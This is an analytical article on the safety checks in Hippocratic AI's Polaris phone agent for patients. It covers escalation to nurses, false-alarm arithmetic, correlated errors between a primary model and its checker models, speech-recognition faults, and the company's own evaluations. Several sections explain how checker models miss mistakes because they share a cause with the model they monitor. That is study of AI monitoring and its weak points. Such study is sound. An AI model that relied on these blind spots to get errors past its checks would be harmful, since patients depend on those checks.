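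The real cost could be several times higher than this estimate. The open model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, and a model of the same size without that design would need more computing. A phone service also needs spare machines for busy periods, and the estimate leaves out the model's replies, speech processing, telephone charges and the staff who take over calls. Still, the estimate suggests that caching matters as much for cost as for delay, and that computing for many checkers could be affordable if enough calls share the machines.

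### What a stronger single model could do with the same delay

Engineers who free up 200 milliseconds can use the time to run a check or a better primary model. Hippocratic AI has done both. In Polaris 2.0, it made the primary model six times as large while keeping the median delay about the same.

A single model could also use the time to reason before it answers, but a quarter of a second is only enough for about a dozen tokens if each token takes 20 milliseconds. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared models on emotionally supportive dialogue, the top-scoring models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took 2 to 22 seconds to begin an answer.

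In April 2026, the realistic alternative to Polaris 5.0 on a live call was a smaller, faster model. In the company's own tests, the best of these scored 87.9% on drug safety and 91.3% on clinical escalation, while Polaris 5.0 scored 99.95% and 99.75%. This shows that a fast general model was a poor substitute for Polaris, a system of 5 trillion parameters trained for the job. It doesn't show how well one specially trained model would do with the same computing budget as Polaris.

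A primary model can do some of its reasoning while it speaks. A sentence of 15 words takes about six seconds to say, and Polaris 6 Ultra uses this time to plan the next one. Six seconds is enough for a few hundred tokens of reasoning at the same assumed speed. It is also enough for a separate checker to read the next sentence before the patient hears it. The tight time limit then applies mainly to the first sentence of each reply, which designers could keep short and free of medical claims.

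## When should a check bring in a human, and what do false alarms do?

Most of the checks described so far deal with a problem by changing what the agent says or does, but some problems need a person. If a patient mentions crushing chest pain during a medicine review, the agent has to hand the call to a clinician. But it can't do this for every ache, because the nurses would soon be as busy as they were without the agent.

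### Three models and one decision

In the first version of Polaris, three models share the decision to escalate. To show why this decision is difficult, Mukherjee and colleagues compare a patient who has a problem at work that is "a pain in the neck" with one who is at work and whose neck "really hurts". A search for the word "pain" would flag the first patient and miss the second, though only the second may need a nurse.

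The specialist works in three stages:

1. A symptom detector reads every turn, in parallel with the primary model, and extracts any symptom that might need a human's attention. If it finds one, the system starts a protocol, which is a fixed set of follow-up questions.
2. The system adds the questions to the primary model's prompt, and the primary model asks them. After each turn, a state model decides whether the patient has given all the necessary information.
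3. Once the information is complete, an evaluator decides whether to transfer the call or let the agent continue.

A false alarm from the detector therefore means a few extra questions for the patient but takes none of a nurse's time, so the designers can tolerate an oversensitive detector. A symptom that it misses never reaches the evaluator. The risk in the second stage is that a patient who is confused or short of breath may be unable to answer the questions, and the 2024 report describes no way for the evaluator to act before the state model's requirements are met.

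To train the three models, nurses played patients with a particular symptom. They then labelled the turn where they mentioned the symptom, the turn where the agent had enough information, and whether the call needed a human. Because each of these practice calls included a symptom, the training could make a model predict problems too often, though the company also retrained the models repeatedly on new conversations.

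In the tests for Polaris 5.0, the evaluator must also judge urgency. In Hippocratic AI's examples, chest pain with shortness of breath calls for an immediate transfer, while mild knee pain after exercise only needs a note for the next visit.

### How rare false alarms add up

Suppose ten checkers each examine every turn of a 60-turn call, and each check has a 0.1% chance of firing when nothing is wrong. That makes 600 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the call is

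1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

With thirty checkers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a call would be 83%. To keep false alarms to one call in a hundred, each of the ten checkers would have to raise one no more than about once in 60,000 checks.

Real errors aren't independent. If an odd phrase always set off all ten checkers at once, only about 6% of calls would have a false alarm, but each of those would have ten or more. The average would still be 0.6 false alarms per call, the same as with independent errors.

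Not all of these alarms need to reach a nurse. Some would only add a needless question or make the agent state a dose again. If the Polaris specialists raise false alarms anywhere near this often, the later stages must filter out nearly all of them, since the system escalates fewer than one call in a hundred.

### Missed dangers and needless transfers

A checker that estimates the probability of danger needs a threshold for acting on it. Let *p* be that probability, *M* the harm of missing a real danger, and *N* the cost of a needless transfer. A transfer is worthwhile when

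*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, or *p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless transfer, the agent should transfer any patient whose risk is above 1%. Among patients just over that threshold, about 99 in 100 transfers would be needless, but the agent would still be right to make them.

Designers can also change the balance between missed dangers and false alarms by combining two checkers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. Suppose also that each checker catches 90% of the dangerous calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and that their errors are independent.

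| Rule for transferring | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | Needless transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 90 | 10 | 99 |
| Both checkers must agree | 81 | 19 | 1 |
| Either checker is enough | 99 | 1 | 197 |

With a false-alarm rate of only 1%, about half of the single checker's transfers are needless, because safe calls greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Requiring both checkers to agree removes nearly all the needless transfers but almost doubles the number of missed dangers. If the two checkers tend to make the same mistakes, the results of both combined rules would be closer to those of a single checker.

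The Polaris escalation specialist is a kind of agreement rule, since a symptom leads to a transfer only if both the detector and the evaluator respond to it. The evaluator also has the answers to the follow-up questions, so it has better grounds for dismissing an alarm than a second model that reads only the same remark. A health system could choose a different rule for each danger, such as letting either of two checkers trigger a transfer for a hint of suicide but requiring both for a sore knee.

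Calling a human only when the models are unsure can miss dangerous cases. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), which tested a hierarchy of medical agents, the agents were more confident in the cases where the system requested human review, so a rule based only on uncertainty would have missed many of them. The paper concludes that the system was responding to high stakes rather than to doubt. Another possibility is that the agents' confidence was a poor guide to which cases needed a person.

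### Fewer escalations in the summer of 2025

Polaris escalated 3.40% of connected calls in June 2025 and 0.77% by August. Mukherjee and colleagues count a call as escalated if it needs an immediate transfer to a human or a review within 24 hours. Immediate transfers alone fell from 1.22% to 0.26% of connected calls.

The paper also gives these figures as the rates for Polaris 3 and Polaris 4, and attributes the improvement to better follow-up questions, which reduced needless escalations "while preserving safety." That is plausible, since a few questions can establish that a patient's dizziness is months old and that their doctor knows about it.

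A system that never escalated a call would have a rate of zero. A lower rate shows greater safety only if missed escalations did not increase, and the paper doesn't report those separately.

This omission matters because the drop is so large. Patients are unlikely to have had four-fifths fewer emergencies in August than in June. Either most of June's immediate transfers were unnecessary, or the mix of calls changed, or the new version missed patients whom the old one would have transferred. A change in the mix is quite possible, since callers will report fewer symptoms per call if the agent takes on more routine scheduling.

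The fall in the escalation specialist's published error rate, from 0.32% to 0.07%, doesn't explain the drop in escalations either. If those rates are shares of all calls, at most 32 of June's 340 escalations per 10,000 calls were errors, yet escalations fell by 263. The reviewers may not have counted cautious transfers as errors.

Mukherjee presents an escalation rate below 1% as a sign of accuracy and writes that escalations occur only when a patient needs a clinician immediately. But by the company's definition, about two-thirds of the August escalations could wait up to 24 hours for review.

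### How to count missed escalations

A missed escalation looks like an ordinary call in the system's logs, so someone has to review the calls that the system did not escalate. Clinicians can review a random sample without knowing what the system decided, but the sample must be large. If they find no misses in *n* calls, they can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the system misses fewer than one danger in 10,000 calls, they would have to review about 30,000 calls and find no misses.

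Reviewers would find misses faster by starting with calls where the detector found a symptom and the evaluator let the agent continue. They would still need a random sample of the rest, because those calls include the symptoms the detector missed. A health system can also check whether patients went to an emergency department in the days after a call, which may reveal dangers that nobody mentioned on the phone.

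A Dutch trial used both blind review and later examinations. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, tested Dora, Ufonia's voice agent, on 105 patients after cataract surgery. This version of Dora interpreted answers with a classifier and fixed rules rather than a large language model. If an answer was incomplete, or the patient asked something Dora couldn't answer, Dora recommended a clinician's review by default. Clinicians listened to every recording without seeing Dora's verdict, and all patients also received their usual care.

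One week after surgery, Dora flagged 51 of the 87 patients who also had a routine phone consultation with a clinician. Only one of the 51 had a problem that changed their care, so the other 50 were false alarms. Dora missed nobody, but because there was only one real case, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity (the share of real problems it catches) is wide, from 21% to 100%.

Most of these false alarms probably came from Dora's cautious approach rather than from misunderstanding. The published accuracy figures imply that clinicians who listened to the 100 recordings from that week would have flagged 44. Reviewers with only a recording can't ask another question, as a clinician on the phone could.

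At four weeks, Dora's symptom assessments missed nothing that the clinicians heard on the recordings, but four patients needed an unexpected change in care when they came to the clinic. Three had no symptoms, and doctors found their inflammation only by examining the eye under a microscope. The fourth had double vision caused by the other eye. Reviewers can use recordings to find what a checker overlooked in a conversation, but they need results from later care to find problems that the conversation itself missed.

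Repeating a question can also hide a symptom. In the first week, Dora missed two patients' reports of floaters (specks drifting across their vision) and asked again. Both patients then answered no, and Dora recorded that they had none.

Reviewers should listen to calls rather than read transcripts. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, patients on two calls answered similar questions with "Some of the time", but listeners judged only one of them frustrated. All three listeners agreed on 75% of one-word turns, nearly as often as on long ones, so people can usually hear what a short transcript leaves out.

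More than one clinician should judge each case, because clinicians disagree about what counts as a false alarm. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with six clinicians on 500 blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients had taken at home. The agent caught 23 of the 24 emergencies identified by a majority of the clinicians. It also flagged 52 of the 363 readings that the majority thought needed no prompt action. But when two physicians re-examined the 17 cases where the agent's rating was furthest above the majority's, they eventually agreed with the agent in all of them. The study comes from the company that built the agent, and the clinicians worked from prepared summaries. Still, it suggests that a single reviewer's opinion is weak evidence that an alarm was false.

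### After the alarm

Hippocratic AI says on its website that Polaris 5.0 routes patients to the right clinician "in seconds", and its *Built For Trust* describes a handover to a nurse during the call. The company hasn't published waiting times or the share of patients who hang up before a nurse answers.

Some arithmetic shows how much the wait depends on staffing. Suppose a service connects 10,000 calls in a ten-hour day and immediately transfers 0.26% of them, or 2.6 an hour. A nurse spends 15 minutes on each transfer and so can handle four an hour. For random arrivals and call lengths, the standard formula for a queue with one nurse gives an average wait of

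(2.6 / 4) / (4 − 2.6) ≈ 0.46 hours, or 28 minutes

A second nurse would cut the average wait to less than two minutes. At June's rate of 1.22%, the service would need at least four nurses to stop the queue from growing. Reducing needless transfers can make patients safer because those who need a nurse reach one sooner.

Even two minutes on hold may be too long for a patient with chest pain, so the agent needs instructions for when nobody answers. In one Polaris example, the agent gives emergency instructions to a patient who may be suicidal while it transfers the call. Hussein lists "feasible human escalation" among the areas a safety evaluation should cover. An agent that phones patients in the evening, after the nurses have gone home, would fail that part of the evaluation.

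Two heart failure trials that Kim and colleagues discuss suggest that how staff respond to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. In Tele-HF, patients reported their condition by phone every day. Over six months, each patient triggered an average of 35 alerts that required staff to contact them, but the trial had no set procedure for responding, and there was no significant reduction in readmissions or deaths. In TIM-HF2, physicians were on duty day and night, followed structured procedures and could change medicines, and deaths fell by 30%. The trials differed in other ways, so staffing may not explain the whole difference in results.

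### What false alarms do to staff

Research on hospital monitors gives some idea of how staff respond to frequent false alarms. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward required no action. Three-quarters of all the intensive care alarms correctly identified the child's condition, so many of those that required no action were accurate. A phone agent can likewise waste a nurse's time with an accurate alert, such as one about neck pain that needs no response.

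The more such alarms a child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. This fits alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alarms that are usually needless. But the study was too small to adjust for workload, and nurses with the noisiest monitors may have been busier. Silencing alarms can endanger patients more directly. In an interview for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, a nurse recalled a colleague who noticed a patient's falling blood pressure too late because someone had silenced the alarm.

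Other evidence suggests that staff prioritize the alarms that matter most. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed high-severity confirmations by one second, while fewer than five extra alarms an hour slowed low-severity confirmations by the same amount. Confirming an alarm isn't the same as helping the patient, but a summary from CHOP, the Philadelphia children's hospital that ran a later video study, reports that nurses took under a minute on average to respond to alarms that needed action.

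Nurses who take transferred calls can't ignore a patient who is on the line, and they receive far fewer alerts than staff on a ward. Alarm fatigue seems more likely to affect the reviews due within 24 hours. Reviewers may start to skim these if nearly all turn out to be needless, as Dora's flags did in the first week. The Swedish results suggest keeping those reviews separate from urgent transfers, so that a backlog of minor concerns doesn't slow the response to chest pain.

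Staff also need to know why an alarm went off. Scientific American reported that a wearable monitor at UC Davis Health often sent nurses alerts they found hard to interpret. A phone agent can avoid this by passing on the patient's own words and answers to follow-up questions, which also spares the patient from repeating them.

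## When do the checkers make the same mistake as the model they check?

Suppose the primary model makes a mistake on 3% of turns and a checker misses 5% of mistakes. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with what caused the mistake, a mistake reaches the patient on

3% × 5% = 0.15% of turns

Now suppose a third of the mistakes come from a cause that also blinds the checker, such as a misheard word. The checker passes all of those and still misses 5% of the rest:

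1% + (2% × 5%) = 1.1% of turns

Over 60-turn calls, that difference means two such mistakes in every three calls instead of one in every eleven. This is a shared-cause failure, in which a single fault causes both the primary model and its checkers to fail.

Adding similar checkers then helps very little. If *p* is the primary model's error rate, *c* the share of errors with a shared cause, *q* the rate at which each checker misses the other errors, and *n* the number of checkers, the share of turns with an uncaught mistake is

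*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ]

Extra checkers reduce only the last term. In the example, a second checker lowers the rate from 1.1% to 1.005%, and adding more can't bring it below 1%. With a single checker, preventing half of the misheard words would lower the rate to 0.6%.

A developer who tested this checker on clean transcripts would measure a miss rate of 5%, but on live calls the checker would miss 37% of the primary model's mistakes. The shared cause would account for a third of the primary model's mistakes and about nine in ten of those the checker missed.

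### Every model reads the same transcript

Mukherjee and colleagues report that Polaris's primary model and the full constellation had the same error rate on clinical speech recognition, 7.3%. The extra models made no difference, presumably because both set-ups used the same speech recogniser and the specialist models read its output. On medicines, the constellation cut errors from 3.1% to 0.01%.

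The 7.3% is probably a share of words, since the recogniser got 7.76% of words wrong in a separate test on medical speech. Many of those errors are harmless, like "the" for "a". The company reports an error rate of 0.5% for medicines and numbers on real calls.

But a harmful error can pass every check. Suppose a patient should have reduced her dose of prednisone, a steroid, to 15 mg, but says she is still taking fifty. The speech recogniser writes "fifteen". The medication specialist compares that with the prescription and returns CORRECT, and the primary model tells her she is doing well. A reply gate finds the reply consistent with the chart, and the form records 15 mg. A clinician who later reviewed the call from the transcript would miss the error too.

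In the audit of Polaris forms, 60% of faulty calls traced back to speech recognition or the surrounding software. These calls fit this pattern because rereading a transcript can't correct a word that the transcript has wrong. The 60% also includes calls where the form model had not been set up at all, so the share due to speech recognition alone is unknown. The audit counted only errors that survived the second reading, so it probably overstates the share of original errors that came from these sources.

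### Hearing the patient correctly

The most direct remedy is a recogniser that uses context. Polaris's newer recogniser encodes the sound and compresses it into a form that a language model can process. That model then writes the transcript, with the recent conversation and patient details in its prompt. Hippocratic AI trained the recogniser on drug lists, forms and policy text, with added noise from clinics, traffic and televisions. The company also invented patient profiles so that the recogniser would learn to use a patient's date of birth, address and known medicines.

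The new recogniser got 7.76% of words wrong on the company's medical recordings, compared with 15.69% for a commercial recogniser. The difference was smaller on general speech, at 5.92% compared with 6.47%, and the new recogniser beat two rivals on only one of seven public test sets. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from medical training and context.

Giving the recogniser context from the patient's record can also create a new shared cause of error. In one of the paper's examples, the agent asks a patient to confirm his address. Without his details the recogniser writes "Gear Boulevard", and with the address on file it correctly writes "Geary Blvd". But if a patient had moved to a street with a similar name, the recogniser could write the old address instead of the new one. An old prescription could likewise lead it to write the name of a drug that the patient no longer takes. A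 checker comparing the transcript with the record would then find that they match, because the error came from the record.

The second look at one-word answers has a similar weakness, because it relies on what fits the conversation. If the agent has asked for a pain score out of ten, the second look changes "fine" to "five", which is usually right. But this method favours expected answers, and in medicine the unexpected answer is often the important one.

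Targeted clarification avoids the problem by getting new evidence from the patient. The agent asks only about the doubtful part, for example "Was that fifteen or fifty milligrams?" It does this when the recogniser has low confidence, when a drug or dose is implausible, or when an answer doesn't fit the conversation. In the comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, errors in clarification and recovery fell from 7.8% with the primary model alone to 2.0% with the constellation.

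The agent asks for clarification only if something looks wrong. The prednisone answer might never trigger it, because "fifteen" is a plausible dose and matches the chart. For high-risk medicines, the agent could read the dose back every time, as Polaris already does with drug names on forms. That would lengthen the call, and some patients will say yes without listening.

General Arabic speech recognisers often get more than 30% of words wrong in medicine names, partly because the dialects differ so much and there is little training data. Polaris has several recognisers vote on each Arabic medicine name, after allowing for names that sound alike or have several spellings in another alphabet. Mukherjee and colleagues say this substantially reduces errors but don't give the resulting error rate.

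The benefit depends on whether the recognisers make the same mistakes. If three recognisers each got 30% of names wrong independently, at least two would be wrong on about 22% of names. Those two would often produce different wrong names, so the system could detect the disagreement and ask the patient. Recognisers trained on the same scarce recordings are more likely to agree on the same wrong name, and the vote would then make that name look certain.

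### An outdated record or a missing fact

The models can share a mistake even when the transcript is correct, if the patient's record is wrong. If the chart still shows an old, higher dose, the medication specialist returns LOW for a patient who correctly reports her new, lower dose. The primary model then tells her to take more, and a reply gate that uses the same chart approves the reply.

Polaris can also use a language model to extract facts from a call, then give those facts to the primary model in later calls. If the extraction model misunderstood the patient, the mistake could affect several calls, and a checker given the same stored fact would not detect a conflict.

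The closest experimental evidence on bad records comes from written radiology questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions. Without supporting evidence, 12.0% of the models' answers could have seriously harmed a patient. A short, accurate explanation by a clinician cut that to 2.6%. Adding one distracting or partly conflicting sentence to the explanation raised it to 3.5%, even though the text still supported the right answer. A record that is simply wrong would presumably do more damage, since nothing in it would point to the right answer.

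Missing facts can also lead a checker to repeat the model's mistake, whether the agent never asked for them or an earlier step, such as a call summary or a policy search, left them out. A checker could recover a fact that was left out by reading the original transcript or running its own search, but not by reading the same summary.

### Different models, similar errors

Even with good inputs, a checker may repeat the primary model's mistake because the two learned from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

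When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Polaris 4's primary model also descends from Llama, so a checker built on another Llama model might make many of the same mistakes. Choosing a checker from a different company may not help much, because after adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their designs and developers differed.

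The 60% isn't a checker's miss rate. If a checker works out its own answer and compares it with the primary model's, a mistake gets through only when both models are wrong in the same way:

*q* = (chance that the checker is also wrong) × (chance that it gives the same wrong answer)

If the checker also fails on half of the primary model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the primary model's errors. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own and so overrated weaker models. It also marked stronger models down for correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. On a patient call, these would be false alarms.

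Shared errors also limit how much voting helps. Wind and colleagues formed four groups of three models. Without supporting evidence, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of the radiology questions. Three models that each erred independently on a quarter of the questions, picking wrong options at random, would do so on about 0.2%. On average, the vote did no better than the best model in the group. Asking one model the same question up to 20 times and taking its most common answer changed the average results by less than a percentage point.

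*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote went against a model that had the correct answer. Instead of following the majority, a clinical agent could ask the patient another question whenever one model disagrees, though with 15 models that would produce a great many questions.

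Agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove an answer is correct either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer to hard science questions, both with high confidence. That comparison covered only 46 questions, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

All of these are exam questions, which often include a wrong option designed to tempt people. Comparing a stated dose with a prescription is much easier, and models may rarely get it wrong at the same time. These results are a better guide to harder judgements, such as whether several mild complaints add up to an emergency. For 74.6% of cases in one task from *CGBench* (2025), a test of clinical genetics, no model gave the right answer, so adding more checkers from that group would not have helped.

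### Programs written independently

Engineers had a similar hope for ordinary software decades ago. If several teams wrote the same program separately, a computer could run all the versions and take the majority result. The engineers assumed that the versions would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million more.

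Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would produce. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. In one shared fault, more than one programmer forgot that the angle formed by three points on a straight line can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

Knight and Leveson didn't think the instructions caused the shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or that testing removes the faults found in only one version and leaves the shared ones. The second explanation would also apply to a voice agent whose developers fix whatever their checkers catch. They cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and said that using several versions could still be worthwhile.

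Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They accepted 48 programs, written in three languages by five agent systems. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometry mistake, and changing the agent or the programming language did not remove the shared failures.

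Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across every possible group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed more than 10,000 tests. At the 95th percentile, among the less reliable programs and groups, failures fell only from 429 to 419. As the formula predicts, voting removed individual programs' faults but not the faults they shared.

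The tenfold excess in the 1986 experiment shouldn't be applied to patient calls, because the programs had exact answers to compute and always received correct inputs, and a voice agent has neither advantage. The idea that some cases are hard for everyone does seem to apply to language models too. On the 15 most dangerous questions in the radiology test, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose an answer that could cause serious harm.

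### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check high-risk medicines, which is closer to a clinical agent's work, but the evidence that this reduces errors is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found only three of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

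Double-checks probably miss some errors because the second check often isn't independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The first nurse shared information that could influence the second in 92.5% of these cases, and the two checked independently in only 1.0%. Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked by choice, but those nurses may have been more careful in other ways.

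A second nurse can help, depending on the kind of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks in a simulated emergency. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* reports that a double check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose only from 9% to 33%, which left two-thirds of the dosing errors undetected. Both double-check rates are higher than the 79% and 17% expected from two independent checks at the single nurse's rate, perhaps because nurses who work together also talk.

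ECRI also describes a simulation in which the second nurse used a checklist to catch medicines meant for a different patient. Detection was 15% with an ordinary checklist and 80% when the checklist told the nurse to verify the patient's identifiers. Similarly, a model told to compare two dates of birth may catch more errors than a model told to look for problems.

Some problems with human checkers don't apply to software. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* blames social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort on a shared task. A model doesn't get tired or defer to a senior colleague, but its developers might accept a weaker primary model because they trust the checkers.

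A reply gate that reads the draft first can be influenced by it, much as a nurse can be influenced by hearing a colleague's answer before doing her own check. The specialists in the first Polaris are more independent in this respect, because they assess the patient's words without seeing the draft reply. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of ways to improve the practice, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish before looking at the first nurse's check. A reply gate could do the same by finding the right dose in the record before reading the draft.

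### What makes a checker more independent

A weak checker can be more valuable than a strong one if it fails for different reasons. Return to the first example, where one good checker lets mistakes through on 1.1% of turns and a second of the same kind lowers that to 1.005%. Suppose the second checker instead works from the audio and misses 30% of mistakes, whatever their cause. If its misses are independent of the first checker's, the two together let through

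(1% × 30%) + (2% × 5% × 30%) = 0.33%

The second checker is six times as likely as the first to miss an ordinary mistake, but it removes most of the mistakes that the first can't detect.

Designers can make a checker differ in its input, data, method or model:

| Difference | Example | Fault it could expose | Fault it could still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a second recogniser that hears the audio without the patient's record | "fifty" transcribed as "fifteen" | a noisy line |
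| Data | the pharmacy's list of medicines dispensed | an old dose in the hospital's chart | a change that nobody has recorded |
| Method | code that looks up a booking or compares two doses | a confident but false statement | a wrong transcript or record |
| Model | a checker from another developer | an error peculiar to one model | a misconception common to many models |

Using a different model to check the same input is easy, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that it gives limited protection. For a medicine, asking the patient to read the label on the bottle may help more than a check by another model, because it gives the agent new speech to transcribe and a new source, the label. This takes time and won't work for every patient, so an agent would have to save it for drugs like digoxin, where a mistake is dangerous.

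Developers can also measure shared failures directly. They could take recorded calls, change "fifty" to "fifteen" in the transcript or put last month's dose in the chart, and count how often any part of the system detects the error. They could then repeat the test with each checker switched off in turn. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers already search for common failures systematically rather than relying on chance to make their components different.

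## What do Hippocratic AI's own tests show about harm?

Hippocratic AI's main safety claim for Polaris is that the agent gave no wrong medical advice on 99.9% of calls. Much of the evidence for that figure comes from clinicians the company hired to play patients and report the mistakes they heard.

### Nurses and physicians posing as patients

For the 2024 report, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited over 1,100 nurses and over 130 physicians, all licensed in the US. Each had several phone conversations with the agent, playing patients from written cases and adding detail from their own experience. They then filled in a survey, which included a question about whether any of the advice was wrong and, if so, how much harm it might do. Sixty of the nurses, chosen at random, also took calls from human nurses who had the same patient details and goals for the call.

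| Advice on the call | Human nurses, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 81.16% | 96.94% | 96.20% |
| Incorrect, no harm | 14.72% | 1.74% | 2.19% |
| Possible minor harm | 4.12% | 1.28% | 1.46% |
| Possible severe harm | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.15% |
| Possible death | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Polaris gave wrong advice on 3% to 4% of calls and the human nurses on 19%, but only Polaris gave advice that a rater thought could do severe harm. The analysis covers about 3,475 conversations with the agent. The percentages are consistent with about 685 ratings by physicians and 2,800 by nurses, so each of the two severe-harm percentages probably represents a single call.

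Two calls are too few to show that the agent is more dangerous than a nurse. The human sample also can't show much about rare errors. Mukherjee and colleagues don't give its size, but if the 60 nurses took five calls each, there were 300. Nurses who made a severe error once in 200 calls on average would have had a 22% chance of making none in those 300.

An error rate of 19% is surprisingly high for working nurses, although nearly four-fifths of those errors were harmless. The testers knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and they may have judged a colleague's loose phrasing more strictly than the machine's. Polaris could also use drug tables and past lab results throughout the call, and it isn't clear whether the human nurses could look anything up.

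The company excluded testers whose initial conversations lasted fewer than 20 turns, or about four minutes. This removed people who weren't taking the job seriously, but may also have removed some who hung up because the call was going badly.

On the rest of the survey, Polaris scored higher than the human nurses for patient education (88% to 78%) and slightly lower for being as effective as a nurse (86% to 87%). The nurses surveyed were also more likely to feel that Polaris had got to know them as a person (78%, against 58% for the human nurses). People may be less likely to question the accuracy of a caller who seems warm and well informed.

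### Where GPT-4 did better

The same report also gives each system's scores on individual tasks. For most tasks, the researchers took an excerpt from a conversation between a nurse and a patient actor, added one last remark from the patient, and had each system write the next reply. Nurses or other reviewers then graded the replies. GPT-4 worked alone, while Polaris used its specialist models.

| Task | GPT-4 | Polaris | Nurses |
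|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a stated dose with the prescription | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotting an over-the-counter drug that the patient's condition rules out | 56% | 89% | 46% |
| Spotting an over-the-counter overdose | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Working out which drug a patient means | 91% | 96% | – |
| Comparing a lab value with the normal range | 78% | 96% | 94% |
| Comparing a lab value with earlier results | 86% | 92% | – |
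| Linking a lab value to a medicine | 74% | 80% | 63% |
| Confirming identity | 96% | 100% | – |
| Suggesting a suitable restaurant meal | 28% | 74% | – |
| Answering questions about hospital policy | 36% | 86% | – |

Polaris scored higher on nine of the ten tasks, several by a wide margin. It scored three points lower on comparing a stated dose with the prescription, the standard example of a medication specialist's job. That difference may be due to chance, since the number of test cases is unknown and three points in 100 cases would be only three replies. Still, the result is no evidence that a dedicated model compared the doses better than a general one.

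GPT-4's sample replies for that task quote the prescription, so it had that information. Spotting an over-the-counter overdose requires knowing the safe limit, which Polaris gets from physician-approved tables. GPT-4 apparently had to rely on memory and, judging by their 58% score, the nurses did too. Part of Polaris's lead may therefore come from better information, which a single model could also use.

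Missing information doesn't explain every gap. GPT-4 scored only 36% on the hospital policy test, even though the researchers put everything it needed into its prompt. In one failed answer, about menopause treatment, it correctly told the patient that the clinic doesn't usually require blood tests, but then went against the clinic's approach by suggesting that her doctor might have ordered some anyway.

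Judging a model on a single reply can also be unfair. When a patient with high blood pressure mentioned taking Advil for headaches, Polaris told them to avoid it because it can raise blood pressure. GPT-4 asked how much they were taking and how often, "to ensure it's safe". The report says GPT-4 failed to address the risk, but on a real call GPT-4 might have given the warning in its next turn.

This comparison can't measure the value of dividing complex work among models, which Mukherjee and colleagues wanted it to do, because Polaris and GPT-4 also differ in their training and in the information they received.

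### The test with 307,000 calls

The company's larger test used the same basic method. Bhimani (2025) explains in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that developers often judge a medical model by the quality of the data that goes into it. Good data doesn't guarantee good advice, so the company tests what the model tells people. Mukherjee and colleagues add that exam-style benchmarks use a few hundred clean questions, whereas real calls can include background noise, vague answers and changes of subject.

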